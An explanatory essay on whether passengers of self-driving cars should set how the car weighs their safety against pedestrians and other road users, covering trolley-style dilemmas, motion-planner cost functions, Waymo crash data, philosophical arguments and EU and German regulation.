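# Asking passengers how a self-driving car should weigh their safety against other people's

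## The dilemmas, the car's software and the steps of the task

A personal ethics setting is a rule or number that the passenger or owner of a self-driving car chooses to determine how the car weighs harm to them against harm to third parties (pedestrians, cyclists and the occupants of other vehicles). The main alternative is a mandatory ethics setting, which the state sets for all cars. A manufacturer can also set the balance without telling anyone. Any car whose software assigns a penalty to harm has an ethics setting of some kind, even if nobody thought of it as one.

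Letting passengers choose requires finding out what they want. Researchers call this elicitation, which means learning what a person prefers or values by asking questions or observing choices. Passengers in a driverless car never steer, so they leave no behaviour to observe, and asking is nearly the only method. It yields a stated preference, which is what a person says they would choose and may differ from what they do when the choice is real.

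The proposal concerns cars that need no human driver. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automation from level 0 to level 5, and *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, by Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, describes the scale in detail. Up to level 2, a human watches the road throughout. At level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. At levels 4 and 5, the hardware and software that make up the automated driving system do all the driving, within set conditions at level 4 and anywhere at level 5.

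### The trolley problem and its road versions

Most of the questions researchers have asked the public derive from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. In Philippa Foot's original case, the brakes of a trolley (a tram) fail, and the driver can either stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think it is permissible to steer onto the other track. Foot compared this with the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, which most people think is wrong although the numbers are the same. She argued that the driver kills someone either way, whereas the surgeon chooses between killing one person and letting five die.

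Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, lists four features that road versions of the trolley problem share. The car has two possible actions, the consequences of each are certain, each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and no action satisfies everyone. In the looser sense that suits real traffic, a dilemma is any described situation in which every available manoeuvre puts someone at risk.

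The best-known road versions come from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, who drew three crashes that a car cannot avoid:

- The car kills several pedestrians, or swerves and kills one passer-by.
- The car kills one pedestrian, or swerves and kills its own passenger.
- The car kills several pedestrians, or swerves and kills its own passenger.

A personal ethics setting could decide the two cases in which the passenger may die. It could not decide between the pedestrians and the passer-by, because the passenger survives either way, so a car would need another rule for that case. The three researchers surveyed people about such cases. Respondents approved of cars that sacrifice a passenger to save many people, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

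Two years earlier, the philosopher Jason Millar had published the tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel. A child runs across the road, trips and lies in the lane. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. The choice is between one pedestrian and one passenger, but the details could sway the answer either way, because the pedestrian is a child who is blocking the road and the passenger is the reader. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide. He thought the person in the car should often decide in cases like this one.

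### How a driverless car picks a manoeuvre

A driverless car's software works in stages. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and laser sensors into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. The motion planner then compares possible trajectories for the car using a cost function, a weighted sum of penalties for such things as collision risk, delay and discomfort, and picks the trajectory with the lowest sum.

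*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a research planner of this type together with its code. A neural network predicts the most likely path of each road user, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The planner generates many candidate trajectories for the car. For each trajectory and each road user, it calculates a risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. Harm runs from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the worst possible injury). The harm estimate depends on the speeds and masses of the two parties and on the angle and place of impact, and it treats people inside vehicles separately from pedestrians and cyclists. By design, it does not use age or sex.

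Next the planner sets aside any candidate that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist is too dangerous, for instance, the car stays behind. The planner then chooses the remaining candidate with the lowest cost, and starts again with new predictions at the next time step.

The software has a set of possible trajectories, each with several mostly tiny probabilities, and never receives a problem labelled "child or passenger". The closest it comes to a dilemma is when no acceptable trajectory is left. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues then ignores delay and comfort and minimises only risk until it finds an acceptable trajectory. The European Commission expert group whose recommendations these researchers follow also regards dilemmas as a limit case of risk management.

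Not all driving software is structured this way. Keeling discusses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's objection that engineers increasingly rely on neural networks, which learn to drive without explicit rules. Keeling thinks this objection is decisive against algorithms that would take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. Neural networks also pose a problem for a personal ethics setting, because they may contain no single number for the passenger to adjust.

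### Driverless travel in late 2026

Driverless travel is now routine in several American cities. The robotaxi company Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). All of these rides are on surface streets. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. The cars had failed to respond properly to a closure and to the police, which did not involve weighing one life against another.

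Waymo's own safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported on an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned in Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the older miles may have been driven by a somewhat different car.

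The data don't record how many crashes involved a forced choice between lives, but they allow a rough upper limit for the most serious crashes. A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer serious crashes implies that about three occurred. Even if all three had been forced choices, that would be one in roughly 90 million miles. At the pace Waymo gave earlier in 2026, over 4 million miles a week, the whole fleet would face one about every five months. The true rate is probably lower. Rear-end collisions were the largest group of injury crashes, with 88, and only seven injury crashes involved pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers.

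The limit, though, misses forced choices that ended in a light injury or, by luck, in none. The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it would leave out a swerve that saved the passenger but sent two other vehicles into each other. This is a reasonable way to match police records for most purposes, but it leaves a gap when the question is how a car divides danger between its passenger and third parties.

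### Are the dilemmas too rare and too certain to matter?

Critics of the trolley approach said much of this before there were any such figures. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) found no evidence that human drivers ever face an instant choice between two fatal outcomes, and argued that programming cars for one would not make them safer. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) called the necessary combination of circumstances "vanishingly unlikely". It noted that such collisions appear in neither the news nor court decisions, while about 40,200 people died on American roads in 2016, and argued that policymakers would do better to think about alcohol and texting. Keeling reports Himmelreich's argument that a car slow enough to choose between victims is usually slow enough to avoid them, and that a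 car too fast to avoid them probably lacks the control to choose.

Bonnefon and colleagues conceded from the start that their scenarios were unlikely, but argued that with millions of cars on the road even improbable events will happen, and that the software must contain some rule for them anyway. So far, the critics have the stronger argument about how often such events happen. If a personal ethics setting governed only forced choices, it would affect almost no passengers.

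A separate objection is that in a trolley case everyone knows who will die, whereas a car has only probabilities. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids hold that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies that a car which minimises expected harm first needs a measure of how bad each outcome is. He argues that trolley cases help to settle that measure, and the probabilities are applied afterwards. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that does not exist but is still useful for real gases.

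This is a good defence of trolley cases as a tool for philosophers who want to know which features of an action matter, but a weaker defence of using one passenger's answers. A person may well judge a certain death and a one-in-a-million risk of death by different standards, so a number derived from their answer to the tunnel problem might not be the one they would want the car to use on an ordinary street.

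The more persuasive reply to both complaints concerns normal driving rather than crashes. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), Goodall observes that vehicles must constantly assess dangerous actions, and that decisions about how to spread the risks of driving among road users have an ethical component. Suppose a car is passing a cyclist while a van approaches in the other lane. If the car holds its line, the risk, using invented numbers, is 8 in a million for the cyclist and 0.5 in a million for the passenger. If it moves half a metre towards the van, both risks become 2 in a million. Leaving the van driver aside, a planner that considered only the passenger's risk would hold its line, while one that weighed both people's risks equally would move over. The car makes choices like this throughout normal driving, although each one is unlikely to result in an injury.

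Simulations suggest that the effect is more than theoretical. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran 683 traffic scenarios at T-junctions, at merges and on a highway with three versions of a planner. The first minimised risk from the car's point of view, the second minimised it from other road users' point of view, and the third used the average of the two. In one left turn at a junction, the first version went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited for it to pass. Across all scenarios, the averaging version lowered each other road user's risk score by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the first version, and raised the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. The version that considered only other people had the highest combined risk, because it put so much of the risk on the car.

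These percentages describe model scores, not injuries. The simulated vehicles around the car followed fixed paths without reacting to it, and the researchers set by hand how well other road users could predict its movements. Still, the study shows that a planner can shift risk between the car and everyone else in ordinary manoeuvres. If a personal ethics setting works through the cost function, a passenger who answers a question about a child in a tunnel is mostly deciding how much room the car leaves for cyclists and when it pulls out at junctions.

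### The steps of the task

Turning a passenger's opinion into a car's behaviour takes several steps, and the early ones can rule out the later ones.

1. Decide whether passengers should choose at all, or whether one setting should apply to everybody.
2. Find out what the law leaves to the passenger, since some of the choices in the literature may be illegal to offer.
3. Work out what the setting changes in the motion planner. The simplest candidate is a passenger weight, a number between 0 and 1 for the importance of harm to the passenger. The remainder goes to harm to a third party, so that 0.5 is impartial.
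4. Look at what people have already said about protecting passengers, which gives an idea of the answers to expect.
5. Choose and word the dilemmas.
6. Put them to the passenger in a conversation. Before anything changes in the car there should be a confirmation step, at which the system restates what it understood and waits for approval.
7. Look for ways in which the conversation itself may have altered the answer or misread it.
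8. Estimate the setting from the answers, and check that the car then drives as the passenger meant.

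## Deciding whether passengers should choose at all

The passenger, the manufacturer or the state could decide how a car weighs harm to its passenger against harm to other people. Some philosophers want to divide the decision between the state and the passenger, and one wants cars that make no such comparison. Most of these arguments concern crashes in which somebody must die, and not all of them apply to ordinary driving.

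### The car as a moral proxy

The best-known argument for passenger choice comes from Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem. In medicine, a proxy makes decisions on behalf of a patient who cannot make them. Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, argues that a device can be a proxy too, if its settings answer a moral question on somebody's behalf. His argument can be put in five steps:

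1. A car that hits the child, or the tunnel wall, carries out the decision of whoever set it to do so.
2. The tunnel problem has no objectively correct answer, so a designer who picks one answer for everybody picks it arbitrarily.
3. The passenger's life is directly at risk, and the manufacturer's is not.
4. Imposing an answer to a deeply personal moral question on the person whose life is at risk is paternalistic.
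5. Designers should therefore leave the choice to the passenger where they reasonably can.

The fourth step comes from medical ethics. In his Robohub article, Millar points out that a cancer patient decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether to have CPR. Doctors may know more about the treatment, but this doesn't entitle them to choose. They seek explicit consent only for decisions serious enough to need it, and Millar thinks designers should apply a similar test to decide when to ask passengers.

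The third step is the weak one, because the child's life is also at risk. A patient who refuses chemotherapy endangers only themselves, so the comparison works best for passengers who want to give up some of their own protection. Millar's examples include two such passengers, an elderly driver who would always sacrifice herself to save a child and an animal lover who would hit the wall to avoid a deer. He also suggests that most people might choose not to swerve. The comparison fails there, because that choice endangers a child who never agreed to it. The proxy argument therefore supports a passenger weight below 0.5 well, but a weight above 0.5 needs a further reason why people may put themselves first.

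One passenger's choice can affect others in the car. For example, a parent who sets the car to favour pedestrians also makes that decision for the child in the back seat.

### Why not the manufacturer or the state?

In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor give another reason to let passengers choose. They imagine a dial with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings, which the passenger can change from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board. They begin with a human driver who did nothing to cause the danger and stays on course to save their own life, killing a pedestrian. They argue that the law may excuse this driver because it cannot impose a choice between lives of equal importance. A programmer who writes the same behaviour into a car is in no danger, and so may be choosing arbitrarily between two other people. The dial returns the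 decision to somebody whose own life is at stake. Whether the driver's excuse would extend to a passenger depends on each country's law.

Their objection to a mandatory setting is practical. If the state required impartial cars, many people might refuse to ride in them and keep driving themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues raised the same worry in their 2016 article, which Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces with notes. They warned that a rule requiring cars to minimise deaths could itself lead to deaths by delaying a safer technology.

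Suppose, for illustration, that human driving causes 10 deaths per unit of travel, impartial driverless cars cause 2, and driverless cars that put their passengers first cause 3. If everyone would accept a passenger-first car, then requiring impartial cars causes more deaths overall once more than one traveller in eight refuses to use them and keeps driving. The worry about refusal is therefore reasonable, but it depends on how many people would actually refuse. Waymo's passengers already ride without an ethics setting, although nobody has told them that the car might sacrifice them.

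Contissa and colleagues also distrust manufacturers, because passengers decide which car to buy or hire, so competition would push companies towards protecting them at the expense of pedestrians. An interview at the Paris Motor Show in October 2016 gives some idea of how this might happen. Morris (2016) reports in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* that Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager responsible for driver assistance and active safety, said that if only one death could certainly be prevented, the car should "save the one in the car". He reasoned that if the car were sacrificed, it would be uncertain what would happen next to the people it had spared.

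The company soon disowned the remark. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement from Daimler, the parent company, that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. Daimler added that it had made no decision in favour of occupants, that German law forbids choosing one person over another, and that the press had misquoted its manager. Car and Driver, which had published the interview, told Jalopnik that nobody had informed it of any error. The Australian site carsales published almost identical words from the show, though both reports may come from one conversation.

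In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) notes that the remark caused an outcry, even though surveys suggest that people would like to ride in such a car. He suggests that those who were angry may not have pictured themselves as Mercedes owners. The episode gives manufacturers a motive to keep quiet about how their cars weigh harm, which counts against leaving the decision to them.

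Von Hugo's reason doesn't justify putting passengers first. If it's uncertain whether swerving will save the pedestrians, the motion planner can assign that outcome a lower probability. A planner that weighs all lives equally would then sometimes protect the passenger because the passenger is easier to save. Giving the passenger's life extra weight as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

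The market argument also counts against the dial. Customers who would have bought a passenger-first car can set the dial to egoistic, and pedestrians will be no safer than before. But an identifiable person will have made the choice, which Nyholm counts as a possible advantage because it may be easier to hold that person responsible for a bad outcome.

### Lin's objections to adjustable ethics

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, called adjustable ethics settings a "terrible idea" in 2014. According to Nyholm, the objection is that some people might choose their settings on racist or otherwise unacceptable grounds. This is decisive against any menu that lets passengers rank kinds of people. It is much weaker against a setting for how much the passenger's safety counts relative to other people's, because that setting contains no information about who the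 other people are.

However, even a single number can indirectly put particular groups at greater risk. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, points out that a car designed mainly to protect its occupants should hit the lightest object available, such as a motorcycle instead of a truck, or a child instead of an adult. A passenger might choose a weight of 0.9 without thinking about cyclists, but cyclists would bear much of the added risk because hitting one does little harm to the people in a car.

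Lin compares this to selecting targets and finds the same problem in cars that try to minimise harm to others. Such a car would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and a solidly built SUV rather than a flimsy small car, which would penalise people for taking precautions. A mandatory setting could do this too, so the targeting problem is an objection to ethics settings in general and doesn't help decide who should choose them.

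Lin also points out that a driver who panics and swerves into oncoming traffic is rarely prosecuted, because there was no time to think. He holds programmers and manufacturers to a higher standard because they don't decide under that pressure. The same standard seems right for a passenger who picks a setting at home the night before. Contissa and colleagues accept part of this argument, agreeing that a choice made in advance removes the usual moral difference between staying on course and swerving. But then their case for excusing the passenger in the same way as a driver also looks weaker, since people forgive a frightened driver partly because the driver had no plan.

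Lin also suggests that whoever brings a driverless car onto a public road introduces the risk, and so may be obliged to bear most of the harm, at least relative to pedestrians, cyclists and perhaps lighter vehicles. If he is right, the passenger weight should be below 0.5 in many encounters. The principle applies better to private owners than to people who hail a robotaxi, and it doesn't help decide between two driverless cars of the same size.

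### The prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who introduced the terms "personal" and "mandatory" ethics setting, argue that passengers would be worse off if they could all choose their own setting. Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In this dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both do worse than if neither had been selfish.

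Ana and Ben are two hypothetical regular riders whose cars often meet on the road. Each can choose an impartial setting or a passenger-first one. The table gives invented figures for deaths per unit of travel among people in Ana's position and people in Ben's.

| | Ben impartial | Ben passenger-first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana impartial | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana 4, Ben 1 |
| Ana passenger-first | Ana 1, Ben 4 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

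If Ben's car is impartial, Ana can cut her risk from 2 to 1 by switching to passenger-first. If Ben's car is already passenger-first, switching cuts her risk from 4 to 3. She gains whatever Ben chooses, and the same is true for him, so they both switch and end up with a risk of 3, when each would have had a risk of 2 if neither had switched. The total rises from 4 deaths to 5 when one of them switches, and to 6 when both do.

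Neither rider can fix this alone, because switching back to impartial while the other stays passenger-first raises one's own risk from 3 to 4. According to Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gogoll and Müller expect even people who start with a generous setting to switch once they see others taking advantage of them. They conclude that the state should prescribe one setting for all cars, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" On this view, the mandate would not override what Ana and Ben want, because each prefers its result to the one they reach by choosing separately.

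### What must be true of real traffic

The argument depends on how much switching changes each rider's risk. Suppose switching lowers a rider's own risk by *g* and raises the other rider's by *h*. When both switch, each rider's risk changes by *h* − *g*. So the riders face a prisoner's dilemma only if *g* is above zero and *h* is larger than *g*. In the table, *g* is 1 and *h* is 2.

In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the self-protective planner lowered its own car's risk score, which is some evidence that *g* is above zero. The other vehicles did not react, so the simulations cannot show what happens when everybody switches.

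*h* is also likely to exceed *g*, because an impartial planner already picks the option with the lowest estimated total risk. If its estimates are accurate, a planner with any other weight can only match that total or do worse, by an amount that depends on the weight. Contissa and colleagues note that at a weight of 0.6 the passenger counts 1.5 times as much as a third party, so the car would never add more than 1.5 units of risk to somebody else to spare its passenger one unit. The two-to-one ratio in the table requires a weight above two thirds. A mild preference for the passenger would therefore do much less damage than the table suggests.

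The riders must also be interchangeable. *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides by Pan (2022), outlines Gogoll and Müller's example of three people in two cars, with each person equally likely to be in either car. If the cars minimise harm, one person dies in a dilemma. If the cars are selfish, an average of 1.5 people die, because the people killed may be the two who are riding together. Each person's chance of dying is then one in two instead of one in three. Nobody knows in advance which car they will be in, so everyone has reason to prefer the impartial rule of minimising harm.

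Pedestrians and cyclists don't fit this example because they have no setting to switch. Suppose the extra harm from both settings fell entirely on people on foot. Ana and Ben would then each go from 2 deaths to 1 by switching, while the pedestrians would suffer 4 more. More people would die in total, but the riders would be better off, so a mandate would no longer be in their own interest unless they also walked a good deal. The case for protecting the pedestrians would still be strong, but it would rest on fairness to them rather than on the passengers' interest.

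Gogoll and Müller also assume that riders care mainly about their own risk. In the table, Ana's switch lowers her risk by one unit and raises Ben's by two, so she would leave her car impartial if she gave a stranger's risk more than half the weight she gives her own. If many people felt this way, a personal ethics setting would not lead to the outcome Gogoll and Müller fear. Surveys can indicate how many do, though people may be more generous in a survey than when setting their own car.

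Finally, the riders must have no way to reward or punish one another. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep cooperating, because each can respond to selfishness by being selfish in return. Strangers in traffic seldom meet twice and cannot see each other's settings, so this condition probably holds.

### Charging for a passenger-first setting

Insurance, like a mandate, could change riders' incentives. Contissa and colleagues expect that insurers would charge more, or cover less, when passengers choose to put themselves first. They imagine a passenger who values their own life at 99 times a stranger's. If swerving has a 2% chance of killing this passenger and not swerving is certain to kill a third party, the car stays on course, even though swerving would most probably have killed nobody. Such a setting makes claims more likely, so an insurer has reason to raise the premium.

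In principle, insurance premiums could remove the prisoner's dilemma while still letting passengers choose. Ana switches because she gets the benefit and Ben bears the harm. If her premium rises by the full cost of that harm, she has to take it into account.

But the price might not deter her. Suppose the units in the table are deaths per billion miles, Ana travels 10,000 miles a year, and an insurer pays 5 million dollars for each death. Switching adds two deaths per billion miles for other people, so her premium should rise by about 100 dollars a year. In return, her own risk of death falls by one in 100,000 a year. Some people would think this a bargain, and a wealthy person would barely notice the charge. Jalopnik attributed some of the hostility towards the Mercedes remark to the image of an expensive car running down a poorer person, and a surcharge that the rich can easily pay would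 invite the same complaint.

Insurers would also struggle to set the right surcharge. They normally rely on past claims, but driverless cars have so few serious crashes that an insurer would have to estimate the effect of a setting from simulations. The surcharge also has to fall on whoever picks the setting. A private owner pays the premium directly, but a robotaxi company insures its whole fleet and would have to add a charge to individual fares. Surcharges also work only if the law makes someone pay for the harm that a setting causes.

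### Cars with no ethics settings

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues from two traditions in moral philosophy that usually conflict: deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have good results, and utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, counted equally.

He assumes that most personal settings would be selfish. Deontologists would object that such a setting uses other people merely as means. A customer may use a delivery driver as a means to get a pizza because the driver agrees to it, but the driver has not agreed to be run over so that the customer's car can avoid hitting a truck. Utilitarians would object that selfish settings are partial and that they cause more deaths, for the reason Gogoll and Müller give.

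He argues against mandatory settings because the state would take a moral decision away from individuals and would itself use some people merely as means to save others. He thinks a majority vote would not make this right. He also gives utilitarians a reason to oppose mandatory settings, based on a version of Foot's surgeon case. Most utilitarians, he says, would not let doctors kill a healthy patient for organs, because people would become afraid of hospitals. A rule that cars may sacrifice whoever is outnumbered could cause similar fear, and far more people use roads than need transplants.

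The remaining option is a car with no pre-programmed rule for choosing one life over another. Bracanović concedes that mandatory impartial settings would save more lives, but he thinks that having no settings best combines saving lives with respecting moral principles.

The argument from fear is the least convincing part. Bracanović says he is comparing concepts, not predicting how people would react. The comparison is doubtful, because the healthy patient was safe until the doctors intervened, while everyone in a road dilemma is already in danger. Conventional cars also kill people who were in the wrong place by chance, and most people still go outside. The objection about means has limits too. Doctors need the patient's organs, but when a car swerves to avoid a wall and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's presence does nothing to help the passengers. Swerving may still be wrong, but for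 some other reason.

A larger difficulty is that a car cannot avoid distributing risk. Having every car brake in its lane and never swerve would spare engineers from ranking people, but Lin replies that hard braking can itself be dangerous on a wet road or in front of a tailgater. Nyholm compares having no program for crashes to leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic because it was supposed to be unsinkable. Outside emergencies, a braking rule doesn't help, because every position a car can take while passing a cyclist divides the risk in some way. Bracanović's proposal can work as a ban on explicitly comparing lives in a crash, but somebody must still decide how to weigh people's safety in ordinary driving.

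### A mandated default with some room for choice

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, proposes a hybrid in which the law would require every car to come with a default setting and passengers would have limited control over it. Formosa draws on research into choice architecture, which studies how the arrangement of options affects what people choose. A common finding is that many people keep the setting they are given.

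The table shows how much an impartial default could achieve. If a share *s* of riders choose passenger-first and the rest stay impartial, the average risk is 2 + *s*. The average is 2.1 when one rider in ten switches and 3 when everyone does, so if nine riders in ten keep the default, it preserves nine tenths of the benefit. But riders still have an incentive to switch, because switching lowers their own risk by 1 no matter how many others have switched. More riders could gradually switch as they read articles explaining how to make their car protect them.

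Limits on the range of settings are more dependable, because they cap what a selfish rider can do. Nyholm suggests general boundaries within which some people might be allowed to be more altruistic than others are expected to be. A range of 0 to 0.5 would let the elderly driver who wants to save the child do so, and would prevent anyone from moving risk onto third parties. Nobody could gain by switching settings, so there would be no prisoner's dilemma. But this range would not help people who refuse to ride in an impartial car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also found that very altruistic settings can raise the total risk.

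A range that extends a little above 0.5 might persuade more people to ride while adding only a little risk for others. Contissa and colleagues accept that there must be an upper limit. In their example, a car with a weight of 0.95 would choose a pedestrian's certain death over a 10% risk of death for its passenger. They leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. This brings them close to Formosa, although they began by doubting that the state should choose between lives. The state would still have to decide how much added risk a pedestrian must accept to spare a passenger one unit of risk. That amount is at most 1 unit if the limit is 0.5, 1.5 units if it is 0.6, and 19 units if it is 0.95.

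## Finding out what the law leaves to the passenger

European Union law already limits how far a driverless car may favour its passenger. The limit is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which lists what an automated driving system must do before a manufacturer can get approval for vehicles that use it. Germany has its own rules on this. A United Nations regulation has yet to take effect, and Britain and the United States have nothing as specific.

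### Lives inside and outside the car in EU law

The relevant rules are in Annex II, among the requirements for emergencies. If some risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Under the next point, the protection of human life outside a fully automated vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside" it.

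Both rules still apply in the consolidated text of 24 March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the amendment that led to that version, changed some definitions and added an annex on automated valet parking, but left Annex II unchanged.

The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles in three uses: driving within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does, driving a fixed route between two hubs, and parking themselves. It doesn't cover a private car that can drive itself anywhere, or a car whose driver must be ready to take over. The scheme that has let driverless vehicles onto the market since 2022 allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The 2026 amendment prepares to lift that cap for valet parking, but an ethics setting would make little difference there, because a self-parking car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone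 in its path.

The rule about lives inside and outside the vehicle applies to the driving system, no matter who chose its settings. A manufacturer that gave passengers a dial would therefore have to show that the car complies at every position. Suppose that swerving would give the passenger a 5% chance of death, and staying on course would give a pedestrian a 6% chance. With a passenger weight of 0.5, the car swerves, because the passenger's risk is smaller. With a weight of 0.6, it stays on course, because the passenger's weighted risk (0.6 × 5 = 3) is now larger than the pedestrian's (0.4 × 6 = 2.4). The pedestrian then bears the larger risk only because they are outside the car, which seems to be what the rule forbids.

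The Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, published by a law faculty in Bratislava, takes the rule to mean that all human life has equal value wherever it is in relation to the vehicle. A manufacturer might argue that "subordinated" rules out only an absolute priority for the passenger, and that at 0.6 the pedestrian's life still counts for something. But the same argument would allow 0.95, and the rule would then forbid almost nothing. A court could reject the equal-value reading, but anyone designing a dial for the EU should assume that 0.5 is the maximum in an emergency.

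As worded, the Commission's rule protects only the people outside the car. It doesn't require exact equality, so passengers can give their own safety any weight from 0 to 0.5.

The lowest weights in this range may still conflict with the law. In an emergency the system must minimise risks to its occupants as well as to other people, and a weight of 0.05 would make the car accept a 90% chance of killing its passenger to spare a pedestrian a 5% chance of death. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", meaning an overall risk to occupants and other road users above that of a comparable vehicle with a human driver. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that very altruistic settings can raise the total risk, so an approval authority would have grounds to ask for a minimum weight as well.

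At exactly 0.5, the tunnel problem is a tie, with one certain death on each side. Contissa and colleagues note that an impartial car could break ties in favour of the passenger or the third party, or at random. A car that always favoured the passenger would hit the child every time, which is hard to reconcile with the EU rule. Choosing at random or sparing the child would be legally safer.

### The EU rules in ordinary driving

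It's less clear whether the 0.5 limit applies outside emergencies, which is where a passenger weight would have most of its effect. For normal traffic, Annex II requires the system to keep appropriate distances, obey national traffic rules and "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". None of these requirements distinguishes between people inside and outside the car, so a planner might comply with all of them even if it passes a little closer to a cyclist to keep its passenger further from an oncoming van.

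The test for unreasonable risk doesn't close this gap, because it concerns the overall level of risk. A car much safer than a human driver could pass easily and still leave most of the remaining risk to cyclists. The text doesn't clearly extend the emergency rule to other situations, but an approval authority might treat it as a general principle, and a cautious manufacturer would keep to 0.5 everywhere.

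### Answers that turn on who the other person is

Being in the car is not a personal characteristic like age or sex, so the ban on weighting people by such characteristics doesn't affect the passenger weight. It does rule out other things a passenger might ask for. Someone may be willing to die for the child in the tunnel but not for an adult, and a car in the EU could not act on that difference. Contissa and colleagues suggest that an egoistic setting could also protect the passenger's family. The passenger weight already covers family members in the car, but a car that recognised the passenger's daughter on the pavement and spared her over a stranger would be weighting people by who they are.

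The regulation does require the car to consider road users' vulnerability, so a planner can allow for a cyclist having no bodywork around them. Age is a difficult case because children are more fragile than adults, so allowing for fragility could mean treating people differently by age. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this difficulty by leaving age out of their planner's harm estimates.

### The German rules

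Germany's transport ministry set up an Ethics Commission in 2016, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, and it published its rules in 2017. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, examines three of them that concern unavoidable accidents:

- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
- Rule 8 holds that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
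- Rule 9 forbids distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who take part in creating the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

The last sentence of Rule 9 comes closest to addressing a personal ethics setting. Under it, the car may not sacrifice a pedestrian on the pavement to save its passenger, because the passenger takes part in creating the risk and the pedestrian does not. It doesn't settle how to weigh the people in one car against those in another, since everyone in both cars takes part in creating the risk.

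The Commission's members could not agree on the reasons for Rule 9. They cited the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment on hijacked aircraft, in which the court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others turns those sacrificed into mere instruments. They also reasoned that nobody knows in advance who the victims of a car's programming will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it eventually harms. But they refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Some members thought that if several people are already in imminent danger, it might be permissible to steer so that fewer of them die.

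The Commission also wrote that nobody should have a duty to sacrifice themselves for others out of solidarity. That counts against requiring a setting that sacrifices the passenger, but not against letting passengers choose one.

The Autonomous Driving Act, which took effect in July 2021, requires an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm, gives human life priority over other interests, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. This rules out the setting Millar imagined for an animal lover who would rather hit a wall than a deer, at least where hitting the wall could kill someone.

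A decree of June 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", a response to the company manager's remark about saving the person in the car. When the car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, the rule forbids giving the occupants' protection priority over theirs. It covers other road users as well as uninvolved third parties, so unlike the last sentence of Rule 9, it also protects people in other cars.

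### What the German Act leaves open

Kirchmair mainly criticises the Act for having no rule about the number of people at risk. It neither adopts the Ethics Commission's ban on offsetting victims nor requires a car to save the larger group. The decree didn't change this. He finds the same gap in the EU regulation, which sets a duty to minimise risks but doesn't make clear whether this includes steering into a smaller group.

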